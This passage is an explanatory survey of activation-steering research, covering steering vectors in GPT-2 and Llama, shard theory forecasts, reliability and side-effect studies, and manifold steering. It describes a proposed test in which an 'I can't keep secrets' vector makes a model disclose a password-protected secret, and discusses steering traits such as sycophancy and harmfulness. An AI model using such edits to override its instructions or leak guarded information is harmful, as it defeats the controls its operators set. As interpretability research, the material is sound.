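Suppose a model had only two activation values at that layer, (3, 1) for "Love" and (1, 2) for "Hate". The steering vector would be the difference, (2, −1). With a coefficient of 5, we add (10, −5). If the user's prompt normally gives (4, 4), the later layers receive (14, −1).

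The team mostly used GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. They added the "Love" minus "Hate" vector before layer 6, where the model has 1,600 activations per token, with a coefficient of 5. The ordinary model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with an insult. The steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The team picked this example from 30 attempts, partly to avoid profanity, and picked each of their other examples from three.

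They also measured the effect. With a vector for weddings at the best layer, over 90% of the model's completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% normally. One could suspect that the vector just inserts an extra word, so they compared it with putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence. They used perplexity, which is higher the more a text surprises the model:

| Change to the model or its input | Perplexity on wedding text, relative to normal | Perplexity on unrelated text, relative to normal |
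|---|---|---|
| Wedding vector | 0.875 | 0.994 |
| The word "weddings" in front | 0.890 | 1.132 |

Adding the steering vector and inserting an extra word both made the model better at predicting wedding text, but only the extra word made it worse at predicting other text. The vector therefore does something different from inserting a word.

The method didn't always work. The team spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL write in French but didn't find one. A reader then got a smaller GPT-2 model to produce French-looking nonsense by adding 56 vectors, taken from sentences that started in English and ended in French. Turner worried that such a large addition mostly overwrites what the model was processing. If so, the French text is poor evidence about how the model normally represents French.

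A single pair of prompts can also differ in ways nobody intended. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore average the difference over many pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h_\ell(x_i, y_i^{+}) - h_\ell(x_i, y_i^{-})\right],$$

where $y_i^{+}$ is an answer to question $x_i$ that shows the behaviour and $y_i^{-}$ is one that doesn't. They add the vector at every token after the user's prompt. Evan Hubinger, first author on the learned-optimization paper, and Alexander Turner, the shard theorist, are both among the authors. They could evidently build and test the method together without agreeing on what a model's goals are.

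### Separate routes to the method

Subramani and colleagues had already extracted steering vectors from a language model in 2022 by a different procedure. They kept the model's weights fixed and used gradient descent to find a vector that made the model produce a chosen sentence. This worked almost perfectly, but each sentence required a new search.

In 2023, Li and colleagues developed inference-time intervention. They trained linear probes to find attention heads whose activations differed between true and false statements, then shifted those heads' activations towards the true side. Turner and colleagues describe this as independent of their own method, activation addition, which needs as few as two prompts, while inference-time intervention needs dozens of examples. Kenneth Li, who led the work on inference-time intervention, which steers models along straight lines, had also led the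 original Othello-GPT study, in which he and his colleagues argued that the board representation was nonlinear.

Zou and colleagues followed later in 2023 with representation engineering, a broader set of techniques for finding and editing such vectors.

Adding and subtracting representations is an older idea than any of these. In 2016, image-generation researchers computed a "smile vector" by subtracting the average representation of unsmiling faces from that of smiling ones. A machine-learning researcher commenting on the GPT-2 work saw all of it as variations on one idea, since averaging differences is roughly one step of gradient descent. The researcher thought the post's phrase "a new way of interacting" with models could mislead readers about how much was new. Turner replied that the paper the critics kept citing had edited weights, which requires retraining, while activation addition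 leaves the weights unchanged.

People read a successful edit in three ways. Turner hoped that it could switch a model's context-dependent values on or off.

Aryan Bhatt, who gave the team feedback, put the case for linear features in a formula. Split the model into its first layers $f$ and the remaining layers $g$. The experiments show that

$$g\left(f(x) + f(\text{Love}) - f(\text{Hate})\right)$$

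resembles the normal output $g(f(x))$ but is more loving, and this holds for many prompts $x$. So one direction has roughly the same meaning across them. The team thought this was better evidence than a successful probe because it shows that the direction influences what the model writes. They also warned that the model need not contain a "wedding" feature, since a vector could produce more talk of weddings in many ways.

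Representation engineering focuses more on control. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) describes it as an umbrella term for examining and changing representations spread over many activations. A researcher using this approach can try to make a model more honest without first finding the neurons that compute honesty, whereas the Othello researchers tried to find the neurons that compute flips.

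All three readings could be true of the same model, so making GPT-2 more loving doesn't favour one over the others.

### A forecast about values

Turner recorded a forecast before the team tried any of this on a language model. In January 2023, having seen the cheese vector work in only a few mazes, Turner conjectured that equally simple edits could deeply change a model's alignment-relevant properties. One example was a "niceness vector", made from prompts that lead to nice and not-nice completions. Turner put a probability on the more specific claim that such edits could quickly remove or modify a language model's values without any retraining:

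| Date in 2023 | Probability | Turner's reason |
|---|---|---|
| January | 60% | The cheese vector worked in a few mazes |
| 4 March | 35% | A few other vectors had failed in the maze agent |
| 9 March | 65% | More results, and related work by others |

All three figures appeared in the maze post of 11 March, two months before the GPT-2 results. This record includes dates, numbers and reasons for each change, making it one of the best in the four testbeds.

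But the forecast was about a model's values, and nobody had said how to measure those. The GPT-2 experiments changed topics and sentiment. A reader objected that the team's name for the method at the time, "algebraic value editing", was pretentious because "we don't even know what values are!" Turner had already dropped the name for that reason. In the same discussion, he wrote that the method might offer anything from superficial stylistic edits to easy control over a model's priorities, and that it wasn't yet clear which was closer to the truth. By his account, the first successful experiments left the forecast unresolved.

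The team also opened prediction markets on the language-model experiments. One forecaster gave a 90% chance that at least one vector would work in a language model, an 80% chance that successful edits could be combined, and only a 25% chance that such edits would be hard to make without substantially damaging the model's abilities. The forecaster was predicting how Turner's team would judge its own results. Still, the forecaster was more confident of a basic success than Turner was of the stronger claim about values, so a basic success can hardly have been a surprising prediction that only shard theory made.

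Turner claimed credit for foresight in 2024, after Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because Anthropic had turned up one of its internal features. Turner wrote of having been "extremely prescient" and recalled giving a 60% chance to the technique being "a big deal" for language models, "well before anyone ran LLM steering vectors".

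The original record supports a weaker claim. Turner gave a 60% chance that the method could modify values at all, and added that whether it would work well, deeply or reliably was "another question entirely". Subramani's group had also steered a language model in 2022, as Turner's own papers acknowledge. Turner deserves credit for taking the idea seriously on very little evidence, and for publishing the estimate when it could still have been proved wrong.

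One reader first called the GPT-2 post the most impressive concrete achievement they had seen in alignment, and thought it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about one percentage point. Later that month they decided that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train chatbots on people's ratings, was more impressive in what it got systems to do. They still thought activation editing had opened up more promising directions. Their change of mind was about how useful the method was rather than about shard theory.

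### What shard theory contributed

Julian Schulz, who also gave feedback, made the clearest attempt to connect the result to shard theory. An agent's weights determine its general behaviour, while its activations mostly carry information about its current situation. If the agent had one overarching goal, we might expect to find that goal in the weights, and editing activations would change only what the agent believes about its situation. But if the agent has several context-dependent values, which of them is active is part of its current situation, so the activations should carry that information. Editing the activations should then change what the agent pursues.

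This prediction could have helped distinguish the frameworks in an agent like the mouse, although it was hard to tell a changed goal from a changed belief in the mouse experiments. It is much less helpful for a language model. Under any framework, a model that follows instructions has to carry the current instruction in its activations, because its weights are the same for every user. A learned optimizer could also keep its current target in its activations, and Wentworth's proposal to retarget a search by swapping its target would be easiest to carry out if it did.

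Turner listed three conditions that would together be enough for a vector to strongly trigger, say, a motivation to be helpful. The first is that the network's weights already contain the machinery for helpfulness. The second is that some direction in activation space engages that machinery without doing much damage elsewhere. The third is that some pair of prompts has activations that differ mainly along that direction. Turner thought the second condition was "probably" true if shard theory was, and that the third would then probably hold too. So even shard theory's leading advocate thought the theory made the result likely but did not imply it. The linear representation hypothesis would support the second condition about as well.

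Turner's update of 9 March, from 35% to 65%, supports the same conclusion, because it came partly from learning of related work by researchers with no stake in shard theory. If shard theorists gave a successful edit a probability of 80%, and people who believed only in linear features gave it 70%, a success would multiply the odds in favour of shard theory by only 80/70, or about 1.14.

GPT-2 is also an odd place to look for shards, because OpenAI trained it only to predict text and never rewarded it for acting in an environment. A shard theorist could extend the theory to prediction, but would have to say what counts as reinforcement there.

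The history suggests that shard theory prompted the experiments. Turner wanted to know how training builds motivations, tried the cheese vector as the "dumbest, easiest first approach", and then asked whether the method would transfer to language models. Leading people to try things is one way a framework can be useful. But Li's group arrived at much the same technique while looking for signs of truth, and image researchers had already used it to find how models represent smiles.

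Tristan Hume suggested a sharper test. Researchers would prompt a capable model to keep a secret unless someone gives a password, then look for an "I can't keep secrets" vector that makes it reveal the secret in a range of situations. Turner gave a 65% chance that a competent team could find such a vector within eight months. Success would at least show control over the model's goal-directed behaviour, not just its tone. But a sceptic could reply that the vector had made the model lose track of the instruction, which would restart the argument over beliefs and motivations in the maze experiment.

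### When steering goes backwards

The early demonstrations mostly reported average effects, but Tan and colleagues examined effects on individual inputs. They used averaged vectors to steer two chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

They measured a model's propensity to show a trait as

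$$m = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-),$$

the difference between the scores that the model gives to the answer showing the trait and to the other answer. They applied each vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of the line is the steerability. If it is negative, the vector pushes the model the wrong way.

In several datasets, the slope was negative for nearly half the inputs. An average can hide this. If the slope is 2 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, the average is 0.5, and the method looks mildly successful.

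Some of the variation came from irrelevant details. Models were easier to steer when the answer showing the trait had a particular label, even though the researchers had shuffled the answers so that it was equally often A and B, or Yes and No, which should have kept the vector from learning to favour a label. The label that helped differed between datasets. Steering worked better with B in a dataset on corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, and with A in one on self-awareness. These details explained much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

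Traits that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in the other. Vectors also carried over fairly well to prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait, especially when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the original and new prompts. The weaker transfer when behavior differs is a practical problem, because people most want steering when a model wouldn't otherwise behave as they want.

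Tan and colleagues suggest that an unsteerable behaviour may not be linearly represented, or that it may correspond to several separate behaviours inside the model. They also allow that their datasets may have been too small or of poor quality. The first explanation would count against a strong linear representation hypothesis, while the second would be compatible with it. A shard theorist could also welcome the second, since a trait name like "sycophancy" might cover several context-dependent influences. Neither camp had predicted which of the 40 datasets steering would fail on.

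Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a way to predict the failures from the training data. For each training pair, take the difference $d_i$ between the two sets of activations. The steering vector $v$ is the average of these differences, and their directional agreement is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(d_i, v),$$

where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Suppose one behaviour has the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) and another has (1, 2) and (1, −2). Both average to (1, 0), so the two behaviours get the same steering vector. The agreement is above 0.99 for the first behaviour but only about 0.45 for the second, where the vector describes neither pair well.

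In tests of Llama-2-7b-Chat on 36 datasets, steering was more reliable when agreement was higher and when positive and negative examples were more clearly separated along the steering direction. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

The measurements fit that conclusion, but they also fit Tan and colleagues' second explanation. If half the questions in a dataset involve one linear feature and the other half another, agreement will be low even though nothing in the model is curved. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to split a dataset with low agreement into groups and check whether each group has a vector that works.

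Another of Braun's results makes it harder to identify a behaviour with a single direction. Seven styles of training prompt produced vectors that pointed in noticeably different directions for the same behaviour but steered about equally well, and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Steerability therefore does not seem to depend on one special vector that every good set of prompts recovers.

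### Prompts against vectors

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared vectors with asking the model in a prompt, whereas the studies above compared vectors with each other. Each method had to make the model work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary instructions. The tests used 500 concepts and two sizes of Google's open Gemma 2 model.

Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades $a$, $b$ and $c$:

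$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b} + \frac{1}{c}}.$$

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" in every sentence. The researchers tried the vectors at 14 strengths, chose the best strength for each concept using half of the instructions, and scored it on the other half.

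They also tested how well the methods detect a concept in a text. The detection score is the probability of ranking a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Method | Steering, 0 to 2 | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning (best of three kinds) | 0.741 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a trained vector | 0.543 | 0.938 |
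| Average difference of activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe direction | 0.098 | 0.940 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, without anyone choosing the concepts beforehand. Its poor score may partly reflect bad feature labels, since Wu and colleagues took them from an automatic process that tends to miss abstract concepts.

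Prompting beat every other method on average, and its lead over vectors was larger in the larger model. Averaged over two layers, prompting's score rose from about 0.71 in the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 in the 9-billion-parameter model, while ReFT-r1's fell from 0.57 to 0.52. Two models are too few to establish a trend. Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025 on its much larger Gemini models, where trained steering vectors performed worse than stronger prompts.

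Turner and colleagues had found the opposite with older models. In OPT, a model without chatbot training, their vector lowered a toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, while the prompting baseline raised it to 0.200. The Gemma models in *AxBench* had been trained to follow instructions, which probably explains much of the reversal, because a prompt works only if the model follows it.

The *AxBench* ranking compares methods. It does not refute the frameworks that inspired steering, because none of them implies that adding an average difference to a model's activations should beat a good prompt. A prompt also changes the activations. A shard theorist can say that it activates the right shards more precisely than steering does, and a believer in linear features can say that it sets many features at once.

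Some of the other scores are better evidence about linearity. Like the average difference, ReFT-r1 adds a single vector to the activations, but it scored more than twice as high. Much of the average difference's weakness therefore comes from how researchers choose the direction, not from the use of a straight line. The linear probes were among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering, so a direction that reveals a concept can be a poor one for controlling it. Researchers who claim that a model represents a concept linearly should say whether they mean that a direction detects the concept or that it controls it.

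*AxBench* also does not test Turner and colleagues' main argument for vectors. They imagine a model trained on writing by eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. The model may have the abilities needed for eloquent mathematics, but if it predicts its training data accurately, it should treat such writing as very unlikely, and perhaps no prompt would produce it. A vector might activate both abilities at once. To test this, researchers would need behaviours that a model can produce but that prompts can't elicit, whereas one can ask for most *AxBench* concepts in a sentence.

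Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, are more relevant to the dispute about values because they concern character traits such as sycophancy. But even a vector that reliably makes a model sycophantic could be activating a shard, changing the strength of a linear feature, or altering the model's representation of what the user wants.

### Side effects

Turner also expected a "be nice" vector to leave other behaviour unchanged to the extent that niceness was the only consistent difference between the training prompts, and that the model represented niceness in a form that combines with other features without interfering with them.

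Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, which first appeared under the name *SteeringControl*, measured side effects across 17 datasets. They tested five steering methods on three models of between 2 and 8 billion parameters, with the aim of changing harmfulness, hallucination or bias. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2},$$

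where $D$ is the set of datasets on behaviours that the researchers weren't trying to change and $y_d$ is the model's score on one of them. Squaring the changes keeps improvements and losses from cancelling out.

Side effects were common but varied in size. Reasoning scores hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in all cases. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and trying to keep the user talking, changed much more, and the largest drop was 76%. Steering models to hallucinate less moved Gemma's answers to political questions to the left and Llama's to the right. No method was best in every case. Methods that remove a direction from the activations generally did best on harmfulness and bias, while results on hallucination depended heavily on the model.

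These results are evidence against the view that each behaviour has its own direction, which researchers can change without affecting other behaviours. They don't refute Turner's expectation, because it applies only when the two conditions hold. If a vector for hallucination also changes the political views in a model's output, the training prompts may have differed in some other way, or the model may not store hallucination as a separate feature. To test the expectation, researchers would have to check both conditions before steering and then predict which side effects will appear.

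### Steering around a curve

In the newest work, researchers question whether steering should follow a straight line. For *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the interpretability company Goodfire asked Llama-3.1 8B questions such as which day comes five days after Sunday, and recorded its activations. The activations for the seven answers formed a rough circle, in calendar order. So did the model's output probabilities, because when it answers Monday, it also gives Sunday and Tuesday more probability than Thursday.

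The researchers then moved the activations from Monday to Friday along two paths, the circle and a straight line. Along the circle, the model's answer changed to Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday and then Friday. Along the straight line, some of the tokens it predicted weren't days.

A little geometry shows why. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a perfect circle:

$$h_k = h_0 + r\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\,u + \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\,w\right), \qquad k = 0, 1, \ldots, 6,$$

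where $h_0$ is the centre, $r$ the radius, and $u$ and $w$ are two directions at right angles. Monday and Friday are three steps apart by the shorter way round, so the midpoint of the line between them is only $\cos(3\pi/7) \approx 0.22$ of the radius from the centre. That is far from every day, and training never taught the model what to do with activations there.

There is also no single vector for "one day later". The vector from Monday to Tuesday is $h_1 - h_0'$, where $h_0'$ is the point for $k = 0$, and it points along the circle at Monday. On the far side of the circle, near Thursday and Friday, the days run in the opposite direction, so the same vector pushes the activations back towards earlier days. A similar effect could explain why Tan and colleagues found that steering reversed on some inputs, but nobody has shown that the traits they steered lie on curves.

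Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* gives an example that doesn't involve language. A small network learned to predict the next image of a car moving in a valley. Its activations for different positions of the car formed a curve, and shifting the activations along this curve moved the car smoothly. Shifting them in a straight line between positions produced garbled images or made the car jump.

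The full paper, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), extends the work to months, letters, ages and an artificial task that the model learns from its prompt. It reports that distances along the curve in the activations match distances between the model's output probabilities. The researchers also searched, without using the curve, for edits to the activations that made the outputs follow their natural sequence, and these edits traced a path of a similar shape. This is good evidence that the model uses the curve, because an accidental pattern in the activations would probably not have reappeared.

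The result goes further than the known counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis because it shows that the circle affects what the model does. A defender of the hypothesis can still reply as Nanda did about Othello and choose different features. Every point on a perfect circle is a combination of the directions $u$ and $w$, so one could say that the model stores two linear features instead of one circular one. But the defender would have to accept that the right vector to add depends on the current activations, whereas the simple recipe uses one fixed vector per concept.

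Weekdays, months and ages have an obvious order, so researchers know what curve to look for, but traits like corrigibility don't. The behaviours with low directional agreement would be a good test of the new method against the old one. If Braun is right that a straight line fits them badly, steering along a fitted curve should be more reliable. Sorting the questions into groups should work better if each behaviour is a mixture of separate linear features.
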